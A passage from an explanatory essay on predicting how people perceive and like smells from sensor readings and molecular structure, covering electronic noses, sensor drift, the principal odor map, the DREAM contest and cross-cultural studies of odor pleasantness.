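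The Ethiopian volunteers had arrived from rural areas about two years earlier and still lived together as a community. The team did not retune the device for them. Its predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.52, which was not significantly different from the 0.64 for Israeli volunteers, and the researchers concluded that the device had captured a part of pleasantness that does not depend on culture. The study was too small to establish that. With 22 oils, the usual test could not have detected a drop from 0.64 unless the correlation had fallen to roughly 0.1. The two groups' ratings correlated with each other at 0.75, which is better evidence of shared taste, although the groups differed significantly on seven oils.

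Haddad's team argue that pleasantness is partly hard-wired to molecular structure and that culture matters mostly through the context in which people encounter an odor. They suggest that the French don't like the smell of their cheese in itself, since nobody in France makes cheese-scented perfume. They expected that Israelis and Ethiopians might disagree more about the same odors in food. If so, the device would predict their ratings less accurately for food than it did for odors in jars.

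The team also could not say which chemical property the device relied on. Many of the worst-rated odorants were carboxylic acids, such as those in rancid butter, or amines, such as those in rotting fish. Zarzo (2011), in *Hedonic Judgments of Chemical Compounds Are Correlated with Molecular Size*, found that larger molecules containing oxygen tend to smell pleasant, while carboxylic acids and sulfur compounds tend to smell bad. Formulas using a few such properties accounted for 46% to 71% of the variation in pleasantness in five sets of chemicals. Zarzo fitted each formula to the same chemicals it described, so these figures overstate how well it would predict the pleasantness of new ones. Still, a device that roughly registered molecular size and acidity might predict pleasantness quite well without capturing much else about a smell.

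### Recognizing a gas before it arrives

Drift is a gradual change in how a sensor responds to the same sample as its surface ages and gases from earlier samples stick to it. Drift makes predictions worse over time, but it can also make test results look better than they should.

In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) examined another team's recordings of ten gases, made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. At least 17 publications had used these recordings to test methods of recognizing gases. Each recording starts 20 seconds before the release of the gas. Dennler's team trained a classifier on the first tenth of a second, when the tunnel held only air. It identified the upcoming gas with 94.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

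The explanation was that the original team had measured the gases in batches, often weeks apart, and the sensors had drifted in between. A sensor's resting value therefore indicated roughly when a recording was made, and the date indicated which gas was used. Subtracting the starting value from each recording, the standard remedy, did not fully solve the problem, because the sensors also drifted within each recording in ways that differed between batches. Dennler's team then chose three gases recorded close together in time, dropped the worst sensor and subtracted the starting values. Accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33% until the gas arrived and then rose to just over 60%. The sensors in this test stood to one side of the gas stream, so 60% may be a little low.

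The same thing could happen with liking. A laboratory that measured flower oils in May and acids in October could train a device whose predictions closely matched people's ratings but depended on the month rather than the odor. In May, the device would rate even an empty vial as pleasant. Haddad's team reduced this risk by measuring each odorant on several days, running a blank vial before every sample and testing the device on odors from outside the training set.

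Place, like time, can mislead a learner. In the New York data, the best network identified the type of scene, such as a park or a library, with 99.5% accuracy, but it identified objects less than 20% of the time. Ozguroglu and colleagues warn that the scene score mainly reflects the network's ability to tell which smells came from the same place. The network may have learned to recognize the background air of one library without learning what libraries smell like in general.

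Researchers can catch such errors by testing on samples from another time. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a collection of breath recordings for disease screening, keeps the training and test weeks separate, because randomly mixing them hides drift and inflates scores. For *SmellNet*, Feng, Dai and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 foods in six sessions each, on different days. Their network took the changes in each reading as input instead of the readings themselves, which suppresses slow drift, and reached 63.3% accuracy. *LDAC-Net* (2026) points out that this method discards the absolute level of a reading, which also helps to identify the substance. Another remedy, recalibrating with fresh samples of known identity, is reliable but often impractical outside a laboratory, according to *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026).

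### Damp air, other devices and missing odorants

*Adaptive E-Nose* explains that humidity and temperature change both a sensor's baseline and its sensitivity. Haddad's team held humidity and temperature constant, which isn't possible over a pan of boiling soup. They also used only one device, so their results cover new odors and new people but not a second electronic nose, whose sensors might give different readings for the same vapor. Feng's team likewise treat their readings as reliable for comparing samples, but not for measuring concentration unless the particular device is calibrated.

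Sensors and noses also respond to different things. According to a review summarized in Dam's *Can Sensors Really Learn to Smell?* (2026), traditional gas sensing has focused on small, highly volatile gases rather than the larger molecules that carry much of the information in odors. Natural gas, for example, is mostly methane, which has no smell, so suppliers add a trace of a sulfur compound that people can detect at around one part per billion. A typical metal oxide sensor would respond to the methane and miss the additive. Two of the ten gases in Dennler's wind tunnel, methane and carbon monoxide, are odorless, so recognizing them is useful for safety but is not a model of human smell.

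### Mass spectra instead of gas sensors

A mass spectrometer gives more chemical detail. In the most common version, a beam of electrons breaks the molecules into charged fragments, and the instrument records how many fragments have each mass. The resulting spectrum can be used to identify the substance. In 2016, Nozaki and Nakamoto predicted odor impressions from such spectra, treating them as plain lists of numbers.

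In *SCENT*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with about 148,000 compounds for which they had both a spectrum and a molecular structure. An existing model turned each structure into a list of numbers, and they trained a new network to turn each spectrum into a list close to the one for its own compound's structure and far from those for other compounds. They then trained a second, small network to predict odor descriptors from the lists made from spectra. The finished system needs only a spectrum, which takes about a minute to record, so nobody has to identify the molecule first.

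On odorants held back from training, about 51% of the system's five top-ranked descriptors were correct, after an adjustment for odorants with fewer than five descriptors. A comparable model without the chemistry training scored 46%, and models given the actual structure scored 50% to 52%. When Zhang's team skipped the chemistry and trained the spectrum network directly on odor descriptors, the score fell to 30%. The team also recorded spectra of a small sample of 30 odorants in ordinary laboratory air, on which the system scored 50% to 51% and the simpler model scored 41%.

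The test relevant to liking used the DREAM ratings, which include pleasantness. Across all 21 rated qualities, one version of the system predicted the panel means about as well as the structural model it had learned from. The system ignores concentration and handles only single molecules, so it cannot yet rate a mixture such as coffee. The spectra also lack some differences that people can smell. For example, the two mirror-image forms of carvone smell of spearmint and caraway but have the same spectrum.

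### Where the liking comes from

Sensors give a learner data about what is actually in the vial. Lee's team traced one sample's buttery smell to a contaminant, diacetyl. A sensitive enough instrument could have detected it, whereas a molecular model had information only about the compound named on the label.

The preference comes from the human ratings, not the sensors. Haddad and colleagues shuffled the pleasantness ratings among the odorants and reran the analysis 100 times. The sensor readings stayed the same, but the average correlation dropped to 0.08. If the team had reversed the scale instead, the same network would have learned just as easily to rate rancid butter as more pleasant than jasmine.

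Bassil calls the Berkeley chip "far more objective than any human nose can be." That is reasonable for its task of recognizing foods and telling fresh chicken from chicken left out for two days. The researchers knew how long the chicken had been out. No comparable fact about pleasantness exists apart from how people respond, so a more precise sensor can't correct the ratings it is trained on.

More sensor data won't fill this gap by itself. Feng and colleagues compare their data with six earlier datasets, none of which has both human judgments and sensor readings. Three have only the judgments, and three only the readings. Their own 68 hours of recordings also lack human ratings.

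The same limit applies to a household robot with a better camera, which could detect a mess more accurately without learning whether the owner minds it. But the camera can also record the owner's expression as she walks in, which is some evidence of what she likes, while an electronic nose pointed at a vial collects no such evidence.

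## Predicting odor descriptions from molecular structure

A molecular model predicts how a molecule smells from its chemical structure alone, without a sensor. Chemists attempted this with rules of thumb long before neural networks. Under one rule from 1973, a molecule should smell of rose if it contains a group of seven to nine carbon atoms with a suitable oxygen-containing group attached. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2022), in *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception*, the preprint of their 2023 study, point out that such rules were often too loosely worded to turn into computer code.

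### Similar molecules, different smells

Even a precise rule has exceptions, because a small change to a molecule can change its smell completely. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of acetone, which smells ethereal, like a solvent. Replacing its one oxygen atom with sulfur turns it into thioacetone, which smells sulfurous and meaty. *GraphNOSE* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) mentions carvacrol, which smells of oregano, and thymol, which smells of thyme. They differ only in the position of one group on a ring of carbon atoms. Very different molecules can also smell alike. Musky odorants come from at least five structural classes, including large rings, steroids and straight chains.

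Lee and colleagues use the name Sell's triplet, after the chemist Charles Sell, for three molecules in which the first is similar in structure to the second but smells like the third. Chemists often measure structural similarity with a fingerprint, a list of the small fragments a molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of fragments they share divided by the number found in either. Suppose molecules A, B and C have ten fragments each. If A shares eight with B, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If A shares two with C, their similarity is 2/18, or 0.11. The three form a Sell's triplet if people find that A smells like C but not like B. A learner that assumes molecules with similar structures smell alike will get every such triplet wrong.

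Receptors help explain these jumps. Sharma's team cite evidence that moving one oxygen-bearing group along an ester, a common type of fruity-smelling molecule, can have a greater effect on which receptors the molecule activates than replacing the group with a different one. The molecule's fingerprint may barely change when the group moves. Reward models have a similar difficulty when a misplaced decimal point in a dose makes good medical advice dangerous, because the two answers look almost identical.

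### From atoms to odor descriptors

Lee's team used a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a graph with atoms as points and bonds as the lines between them. Each atom starts with a list of numbers for properties such as its atomic number, its charge and how many hydrogen atoms are attached to it. Each bond has a similar description, including whether it is part of a ring.

The network then updates each atom's numbers in rounds by combining them with the numbers of the atoms bonded to it, a method called message passing. A much simplified example compares ethanol and dimethyl ether, two molecules made of the same atoms, leaving out the hydrogen. Each carbon starts at 0 and each oxygen at 1. In every round, each atom's value increases by half the sum of its neighbors' values.

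| | Ethanol (C–C–O) | Dimethyl ether (C–O–C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| After one round | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| After two rounds | 0.25, 1, 1.25 | 1, 1.5, 1 |
| Sum over atoms | 2.5 | 3.5 |

After two rounds, even the values of the carbon at the far end of ethanol partly reflect the oxygen. The two molecules started with the same set of values, but now have different sums because their atoms are arranged differently. In the real network, training determines the rule for combining atoms' numbers. *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations* (Qian, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 45 starting numbers per atom and two rounds of message passing. It adds up the atoms' lists to get a single list for the molecule, which then passes through four more layers. The last of these layers has 256 numbers, from which the network calculates 138 outputs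 between 0 and 1, one for each odor descriptor.

The training examples came from two fragrance-industry databases, GoodScents and Leffingwell, which together describe about 5,000 molecules. The team merged spelling variants and dropped descriptors that appeared 30 times or fewer, which left 138, from "alcoholic" to "woody" and including "odorless". The labels record only whether a descriptor applies, not how strongly. Some descriptors apply to far more molecules than others. In the public version of the data, Sharma's team counted 1,902 fruity molecules but only 98 musky ones.

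Training adjusts the network to reduce its total error. If a molecule has a descriptor and the network's output for it is *q*, the error is −log(*q*). If the molecule lacks the descriptor, the error is −log(1 − *q*). An output of 0.9 for "garlic" therefore gives an error of about 0.1 if the molecule is garlicky and 2.3 if it isn't. The team gave errors on rare descriptors more weight because the network could otherwise get a low total error by almost never predicting descriptors such as musk.

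They measured how often the network scored a molecule with a given descriptor above one without it. Guessing would get 50% of such pairs right. On molecules held back from training, the network got 89%. The best random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, got 85% using fingerprints.

The 256 numbers in the second-to-last layer serve as a molecule's coordinates in the principal odor map. The model computes each of its 138 outputs from these coordinates using only a weighted sum and a squashing function, so training pushes molecules with similar descriptors toward similar positions. Jasmine and lavender odorants end up in neighboring areas within a larger floral region. In the preprint, Lee and colleagues report that distances between groups of odorants on a two-dimensional summary of the map correlated at 0.73 with distances based on their descriptors, compared with −0.12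 for a map made from fingerprints.

Other learners can reuse the coordinates. The distance between two molecules' coordinates indicates how alike they smell, and a simple formula fitted to the coordinates can predict the lowest concentration people can detect. Lee's team used such formulas to match or beat a standard chemical model on several older datasets, including the one from the DREAM contest.

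### The test on new odorants

High scores on held-back molecules can be misleading, because those molecules and their labels come from the same databases as the training examples. Lee's team therefore bought molecules that were in neither database and had people smell them. They started from a catalog of about a million chemicals and removed those that were expensive, possibly harmful or probably odorless. Among the rest, they looked for molecules that a learner relying on structural similarity should get wrong. Some closely resembled a known odorant but, according to the models, would smell different from it. Others were structurally unlike any known odorant with the descriptor the models predicted for them.

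The panelists came from the Philadelphia area and trained at home over video calls. They learned 55 of the 138 descriptors by smelling reference samples, such as a crayon for "waxy", garlic powder for "garlic", and pennies rubbed on the skin for "metallic". Of the 26 people who started, 18 joined the panel because they used words sensibly and their repeated ratings correlated with their first ones above 0.35. At least 15 of them rated each of 400 new odorants twice, scoring every descriptor that applied from 1 to 5. The average ratings had a test-retest reliability of 0.80. The panelists also rated how pleasant each odorant was, but the network had no output for pleasantness, so the test did not cover liking.

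The team dropped 77 odorants, mostly because they smelled too faint or were known or suspected to be contaminated. They compared the network's 55 predictions for each remaining molecule with the panel mean, after subtracting each descriptor's average across all molecules. Without that step, a learner could score well by predicting "sweet", the most common descriptor, for every molecule.

The network came closer to the panel mean than the median panelist did for 53% of the 323 molecules, and a random forest trained on the same data did so for 41%. The median panelist is whoever ranks in the middle for closeness to the mean on a given molecule, so the person can change from one molecule to the next. If a model and the median panelist were equally good, chance could easily produce a result of 53% with this many molecules but would be unlikely to produce 41%. The network therefore roughly tied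 with the median panelist, as Lee and colleagues say in their discussion, and the random forest, an older method, did worse.

Some figures changed between the preprint, which other writers still quote, and the published paper. The 53% and 41% stayed the same.

| | Preprint, 2022 | Published paper, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| New odorants kept for the test | 320 of 400 | 323 of 400 |
| Descriptors on which the network beat the median panelist | 32 of 55 | 30 of 55 |
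| Checked samples whose smell came from contaminants alone | 18 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| How the team chose 41 new triplets | With the network's help | From the panel's ratings, without the network |

The network did best on descriptors with a clear chemical cause. Garlic smells usually come from sulfur and fishy smells from amines, which are nitrogen compounds, so it predicted "fishy" well even with few training examples. It clearly failed only on "musk", where its performance fell outside the range of the panelists. It had few musky training examples, spread across several unrelated structures. The panelists also agreed poorly about musk, perhaps partly because people's receptor genes affect how they smell it, so the panel mean was less reliable for that descriptor.

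### What "human-level" means

Lee and colleagues call the result human-level odor description. That label is accurate if it means that the network matched the panel mean about as closely as a typical panelist did. The result does not show that the network can smell as well as a person or describe what a particular person smells.

As in Haddad's test of an electronic nose, one person's ratings are a weak standard because they include personal taste and inconsistency. Suppose that 30% of the variance in a single rating is shared across people, 40% comes from stable personal differences and 30% comes from inconsistency. Averaging a panelist's two ratings halves the inconsistency to 15%, so her correlation with the true mean is √(30 / (30 + 40 + 15)), or 0.59. A learner with a correlation of 0.60 would beat her, even if inconsistency were the only error in her reports of her own experience.

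In the same example, the average of three panelists' ratings would reach √(30 / (30 + 55/3)), or 0.79, far above the learner. The actual results also leave room for improvement. A panel reliability of 0.80 puts the noise ceiling for one round of ratings at about 0.89, but even on sulfur compounds, the network's best of ten common chemical classes, its average correlation with the panel mean was 0.52. The 0.89 and 0.52 are only roughly comparable, because the reliability pools all molecules and descriptors, while the 0.52 averages separate scores for each molecule.

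The panelists and the network also had different tasks. The researchers asked panelists what they smelled, then scored their answers as predictions of the group's average. A panelist who knew that most people find an odorant floral, but who smelled only soap, had to answer "soapy," which lowered her score. She might have scored higher if asked to guess the average. The network was trained only to predict the descriptors people attach to molecules, and had no experience of its own to report.

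Many of the vials contained more than the chemical on the label, and the panelists could smell everything in them. This gave the panelists one advantage over the network, so the network's tie with the median panelist is impressive.

The network is therefore much more useful for describing a molecule to the public than to one customer. Lee's team say they designed it to predict the population average and that it does not yet account for individual differences. This test could not support the far broader claim that Osmo's founder now makes for the company's model.

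### Contaminated samples

A trace of a powerful odorant can overwhelm the smell of the chemical it contaminates. Lee's team checked 50 of their samples with gas chromatography, which separates a sample into its components. An expert sniffed each component as it left the instrument, and the team identified it with a mass spectrometer. This shows which component causes which smell.

The chemical on the label alone caused the smell in only 11 of the 50 samples. Contaminants made a minor contribution in 15, made a major one in 5, and caused the smell by themselves in 15. The team could not determine the cause in the other 4. The preprint had no separate category for major contributions, which may explain why its count of 18 fell to 15.

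These samples were atypical. The team chose them partly because the panelists disagreed with one another or with the network, and fishy and garlicky smells, which contaminants often produce, were overrepresented. The team estimated that about 31.5% of the full set had significant contamination. They removed 32 odorants for known or suspected contamination, so dozens of contaminated ones probably remained in the test.

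Contamination can also make the network look better than it is. The panel and the network both described isobornyl methylacrylate as piney and floral. The pure chemical smells only floral, and the piney smell came from borneol, a closely related contaminant. So the network was marked correct for predicting a smell the molecule doesn't have. The team estimated that with pure samples, the network's score would rise for 6 of the 50 chemicals, fall for 6 and stay the same for 21. They couldn't tell for the other 17.

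In these cases, the panelists accurately described what was in the vial, but the record of what they had smelled was wrong. Collecting more ratings would not correct this error or the effect of a misleading name on the vial. Developers who collect ratings of a chatbot's answers would have the same problem if the raters had seen a broken image that the stored text left out.

### The 41 new triplets

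Lee's team also tested the network on Sell's triplets. Each new triplet had one known odorant, called the anchor, and two new ones. One new odorant was structurally similar to the anchor, and the other smelled more like the anchor. The network had to predict which one smelled closer to it.

In the preprint, the team used the network to find triplets and then had the panel confirm them. This method could show whether the network's surprising predictions tend to be right, but not how many surprising cases it misses. For the published paper, the team picked triplets from the panel's ratings without using the network. As a check, they asked panelists directly how similar the odorants smelled, and the answers agreed in 90% of the triplets.

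The network got 50% of the triplets right, about the same as random guessing, and the random forest got 19%. The random forest did worse than chance because the team had chosen triplets in which structural similarity points to the wrong answer. Structural similarity misled the network less, but this test gives no evidence that the network could identify which molecule smelled closer.

Wadell's team later did somewhat better on the same triplets. They trained a much larger network to fill in hidden parts of 245 million molecules written as strings of characters, then tuned it on the 5,000 labeled odorants that Lee's team had used. They made their predictions before receiving the panel's answers, and 64.3% were right. That percentage fits 27 correct out of 42, although the team reports 41 triplets. Guessing would do that well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but far from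 conclusive.

### Flies, mosquitoes and mice

Since Lee's team trained the network on English words, the principal odor map could reflect how perfumers talk. The best evidence against this comes from animals, which have no words for smells. Qian's team tested the map on 16 datasets from nine species, including humans, mice, fruit flies and mosquitoes. The datasets include the responses of single receptors, brain activity and animal behavior. In one experiment, researchers coated a mosquito feeder with a fragrance molecule and counted how many mosquitoes refused the blood inside.

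The team kept the network fixed and trained a new random forest on its 256 coordinates for each dataset. On nearly all the smell datasets, these forests predicted the animals' responses at least as well as forests that used standard chemical descriptions, and usually better. Some of the species diverged from humans about 500 million years ago, and insects evolved their smell receptors independently.

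The coordinates seem to capture something specific to smell, rather than being a good general description of small molecules. Qian and colleagues tested this by using them to predict properties unrelated to smell, such as drug side effects and electronic properties, and found no consistent advantage over standard descriptions. The coordinates did worse than standard descriptions at predicting which molecules bind to certain receptors outside the nose, including some for serotonin and dopamine. The lack of advantage persisted when the team used only odorants from the original training set, so unfamiliar molecules did not explain it. Training on words gathered for the fragrance trade thus seems to have taught the network something about smell that many animals share.

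The team's explanation is metabolism, the chemical reactions by which living things turn one molecule into another. They counted the minimum number of reactions needed to turn one odorant into another and compared it with the distance between the two on the map. The correlation was 0.93, against 0.71 for Tanimoto distance. Odorants found in the same essential oil also tend to be closer on the map than their structures would suggest. Qian's team propose that many species evolved to detect the state of living things, such as whether a fruit is ripe, and so came to treat molecules from the same process as similar.

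The animal data fit this idea but don't establish it. They also don't rule out a simpler account for humans, that people describe two molecules in the same way because they have smelled them together in the same source, such as orange peel. Either way, the network may have learned which molecules occur together in nature. That would support the earlier suggestion that people who like floral odorants are responding to flowers rather than to chemistry.

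These results provide little evidence about liking. In the fruit fly experiment, the insects chose between two arms of a maze, and the original data recorded whether an odorant attracted or repelled them. For their test, Qian's team put strong attraction and strong aversion in one category and everything else in the other. A learner could get a perfect score by predicting which odorants flies react to strongly, without any information about which ones they like. The mosquito experiments do concern avoidance, but the new forests learned that from the mosquitoes' behavior, not from the map.

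### Newer models and what they rely on

Later networks have modestly raised the scores on the original descriptors. Sharma's team built a network in which every atom exchanges information directly with every other atom, instead of only with its neighbors. It put 89.0% of pairs in the right order, compared with 87.1% for an open-source copy of Lee's network on the same split of the data, and had about a sixth as many adjustable weights. A simple weighted sum of standard structural fragments reached 84.8%, so most of what these networks predict can be predicted from a list of a molecule's parts. Wadell's team report 91.5%, but on a different split.

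Better networks cannot recover information missing from the data. Sharma and colleagues point out that their input omits the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms, so mirror-image molecules have identical inputs even when people can smell the difference. The labels also leave out concentration. Furaneol, for example, smells of strawberry when weak and of caramel when strong.

Zanineli, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Molecular Signatures of Human Odor Perception*, tried to find out which properties of a molecule matter for its smell. They calculated 80 properties for each of 3,445 odorants. Of the properties, 21 describe structure, 9 describe how electric charge and electrons are distributed, and 50 describe how the molecule vibrates. They trained a separate random forest for each of 113 odor descriptors and measured how much each forest relied on each property.

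No one kind of property dominated overall. The forests relied most on electronic properties for garlic, onion and meaty smells, on structure for mint, popcorn and fishy smells, and on vibration for cherry and horseradish. This is consistent with smell having no single measure comparable to wavelength for color. It may also explain why musk is difficult, since the forest for musk used several kinds of property at once.

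The results do not settle the old dispute over whether receptors detect a molecule's shape or its vibrations. A molecule's vibrations depend on its bonds, so a forest can use them to identify chemical groups even if the nose responds only to shape. The team also added up the importance of the properties of each kind, which may favor vibration because 50 of the 80 properties are vibrational. Zanineli and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish a mechanism.

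The strength of a smell needs a separate prediction. Lee's team had diluted their odorants to about equal strength, and their map can't predict how intense a given dose will smell. *Machine learning for smell* (Fichtelmann and Westermayr, 2025) combined two public sources to sort 2,056 molecules into four classes: odorless, low, medium and high. The best model put more than 60% of new molecules in the right class, and most of its mistakes were off by only one class. It relied heavily on size and polarity (how unevenly charge is spread over the molecule), which affect whether a molecule can evaporate and reach the receptors.

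That model gives each molecule one odor strength, whatever the dose. Predicting whether people will like a smell also requires the dose, because dose can change what a molecule smells like as well as how strong the smell is. Qian's team mentions fruity compounds that smell sulfurous at higher concentrations. A learner that receives only the structure has to predict the same smell at both concentrations.

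## Predicting pleasantness for the average person and for one person

Lee's team trained the principal odor map on odor descriptors, not on how much people liked the odors. Long before that, Khan, Luk and colleagues had used a much simpler method to predict liking from molecular structure in *Predicting odor pleasantness from odorant structure* (2007).

Chemistry software can calculate thousands of properties for a molecule, many of them correlated. For example, weight, number of atoms and number of bonds all increase with size. Principal component analysis combines correlated properties into one weighted sum, chosen so that the molecules differ on it as much as possible. Khan's team applied this method to the properties of a large set of molecules and, separately, to people's descriptions of odors. The main weighted sum for the descriptions reflected pleasantness, and the main one for the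 chemical properties correlated with it. The team could therefore use chemical properties alone to predict how pleasant people would find the smell of new molecules.

The match is surprising because the analysis found the chemical axis without any information about smell. Khan's team concluded that pleasantness is partly innate, though they accept that experience strongly shapes smell. Zarzo reads the axis as mostly a measure of molecular size, since it accounted for 32% of the variation in the molecules' properties and gave a high weight to the number of non-hydrogen atoms. In the more varied DREAM data, size alone correlated with pleasantness at only 0.16, or less than 3% of the variance.

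### The DREAM contest

Keller, Gerkin and colleagues (2017) report the results of the DREAM contest in *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules*. The organizers gave 22 teams a list of 4,884 chemical features for each of 476 molecules, including types of atom, common chemical groups and measures of shape. The teams also received 49 people's ratings of 338 of the molecules. The organizers used ratings of another 69 molecules for a leaderboard during the contest, and released those ratings near the end. They kept the ratings of the last 69 hidden for the final test. With ten times as many features as molecules, a learner can always find a combination that fits the known ratings by accident, so only the hidden molecules could show whether it had learned anything general.

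| Correlation with the hidden ratings | Panel mean | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Pleasantness | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 19 odor descriptors | 0.55 | 0.21 |

The best model predicted the group's average pleasantness ratings well, with a correlation of 0.71, and did better on these data than Zarzo's formulas and a linear model in the style of Khan's. With 69 test molecules, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.81. There is still plenty of room for improvement. Even if any two volunteers' ratings correlated at only 0.2, the average of 49 people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.92, and a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.96. A correlation of 0.71 captures a little over half of the variance that a perfect model would capture.

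Some of the features that helped predict pleasantness have little to do with why anyone likes a smell. For example, pleasantness correlated at 0.18 with a molecule's similarity to paclitaxel, a cancer drug. Paclitaxel is a very large molecule, so similarity to it may partly reflect size or complexity. Other features make more sense. In the random forests built by the team that won the individual task, two of the most useful features for pleasantness detected esters and ethers, which often smell pleasant, and sulfur or iodine, which lowered the ratings.

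The choice of molecules also affects what a score of 0.71 means. Keller and Vosshall, who collected the ratings, report that people did not recognize 70% of the samples they could smell, and that they generally rated unfamiliar smells as neutral. The four best-liked samples were vanillin and the closely related ethyl vanillin, each at two concentrations. Four of the ten least-liked samples contained sulfur. A learner could achieve much of the 0.71 by recognizing vanilla and sulfur and predicting a neutral rating for most of the rest.

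### How the winners handled individuals

*Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* describes the method that won the individual task. The team trained a separate random forest of 100 decision trees for each person and each rated quality, or 1,029 forests in all. But they did not train a person's forest on that person's own ratings. They used a blend:

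target = 0.2 × own rating + 0.8 × panel mean.

If a volunteer gave a molecule 90 and the panel mean was 40, her forest learned to predict 50. In the notation used earlier, the target keeps all of *m* but only a fifth of *p* and *e*. Most molecules had only one rating per person at each concentration, which is too few to separate *p* from *e*. A weight of 0.2 on the person's own rating gave the best predictions of the several weights tried. For the 19 odor descriptors, using only people's own ratings gave the worst predictions.

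The individual score of 0.41 doesn't show that the forests learned anyone's personal taste, because a single prediction shared by all 49 people might score as well. Suppose we used the best group prediction, which correlates with the panel mean at 0.71, for everyone. If two people's ratings correlate at *a*, one person's ratings correlate with the true mean at √*a*. As long as the prediction's errors are unrelated to that person's taste, the shared prediction should correlate with their ratings at about 0.71 × √*a*. With *a* at one third, that gives 0.41. If the volunteers agreed more than that, the shared prediction would have scored higher than the personal ones, but if they agreed less, the forests probably did learn some personal taste. The cleanest test is to compare the personal forests with forests trained only on panel means.

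The accuracy of the individual predictions also varied greatly from person to person, which an average score does not show. For the best-predicted volunteer, the correlation exceeded 0.5 on 16 of the 21 qualities.

### A limit set too low

The contest's organizers write that their models' accuracy "closely approaches a key theoretical limit." They estimated this limit from the 20 molecules that each person had rated twice. They reasoned that no prediction should correlate with people's ratings better than the same people's second ratings do, so they treated the test-retest correlation as the maximum.

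That maximum is too low, because a test-retest correlation of *r* gives a noise ceiling of √*r*, which is higher. Across the 21 qualities, the organizers compared the model's correlations with the test-retest correlations and found a slope of 0.80, where 1 would mean optimal performance. In the table, this slope is taken to mean that the model reached 80% of each test-retest correlation.

| Test-retest correlation | Model's correlation | Noise ceiling | Share of predictable variance captured |
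|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 45% |

In the middle row, the model captures 0.40², or 16%, of the total variance. A perfect learner, one that reached the organizers' limit, would capture 50%, so the model captures about a third of the variance that can be predicted.

The organizers also report that the model's correlation was significantly below the test-retest correlation for only one quality, "burnt". But with 20 molecules, the test could easily miss a real gap. Those molecules also came from the training set, which would inflate the model's correlation unless the organizers fitted the model without them.

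Another study allows a rough estimate of how much predictions of one person's pleasantness ratings could improve. In *From musk to body odor* (2022), Li, Kamarck and colleagues had people in China and New York rate the intensity and pleasantness of up to ten odors, and found test-retest correlations of 0.75 and 0.69 in the two groups. If reliability is 0.69, the noise ceiling for one person (the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach with their ratings) is 0.83, and the DREAM score of 0.41 captures about a quarter of the predictable variance. Li's team consider their reliability high for the field, but even with a reliability of 0.5, the DREAM score would capture only a third. A score of 0.41 would be the limit only if people's repeated ratings correlated at 0.17.

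The same organizers say there is "still much room for improving" the individual predictions. The arithmetic supports this better than it supports the claim about the limit.

### How much of liking is personal

To improve individual predictions, a learner needs stable personal taste to learn. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, seem to have found a great deal of it. They tested 225 people from nine non-Western cultures, ranging from hunter-gatherers in the rainforest to office workers in Mexico City. Each person smelled ten pens, each containing a different odorant, and lined them up from most to least pleasant. The identity of the odorant explained 41% of the variance in the rankings, culture explained 6% and individual differences 54%. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

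The study's summary calls the 54% "individual variability or personal taste", but this figure is what remains after accounting for odorant and culture, so it includes people's inconsistency as well as their taste. Each person ranked the pens for pleasantness only once, so there is no second ranking to show how consistent they were. They could sniff the pens again while sorting them, which probably reduced careless errors. Arshamian's team acknowledge in the body of the paper that the 54% mixes taste with inconsistency, and they estimate the split, but without repeated rankings any such estimate has to rely on outside data or an assumption.

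The split between stable taste and inconsistency depends heavily on that assumption. Odorant and culture together explain about 46% of the variance. If a second ranking had correlated with the first at 0.69, the lower of the two figures from Li's team, stable taste would account for 69 − 46 = 23% and inconsistency for 31%. Taste would account for 44% at a correlation of 0.9 and only 4% at 0.5.

The 41% for odorants also depends on the choice of odors. Arshamian's team picked ten that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant in the ratings behind the DREAM contest, and their ratings were more spread out than those of 99.8% of random sets. Ten similar floral odors would have produced a much smaller figure.

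The finding that culture explains little is more secure. When the researchers randomly reassigned people to cultures, culture still explained 2%, so part of the 6% is chance. Two people from the same culture put about 66% of odor pairs in the same order, and two people from different cultures about 64%. Even so, the average rankings of different cultures correlated at 0.82, because averaging cancels out personal differences.

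A model trained on New Yorkers' ratings of the other 466 DREAM molecules matched people's rankings better than other individuals from their own culture did. But as with Haddad's electronic nose, one person's rankings are a weak standard to compare a model against.

Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, doubt that preferences are so universal. They collected ratings of 15 odors from 582 people, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Yali farmers in New Guinea, and Poles. Odor identity explained 14% of the variance and population explained 7%. Odor, population and their combination together explained 28%, which leaves about 7% for the combination. This last figure measures how far populations differ about particular odors, such as the Yali's greater liking for onion. It is comparable to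 Arshamian's 6%, so the two studies agree on this point. The 7% for population alone reflects some populations liking the whole set less than others, as the Hadza did. Rankings can't show this because every participant assigns the same ten ranks.

Their figures for odor identity differ more, at 14% and 41%. The choice of odors probably explains some of the gap, and rating scales explain more, since they let some people rate everything high. Familiarity explained 37% of the variance in liking in the four populations that reported it, more than either odor or population did, though people may have become familiar with odors because they already liked them. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, which covers 909 people in 16 regions, reports that odor intensity depended more on region than odor pleasantness did.

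A learner that knows where someone lives therefore gains little information about which smells she likes.

### A receptor that divides people

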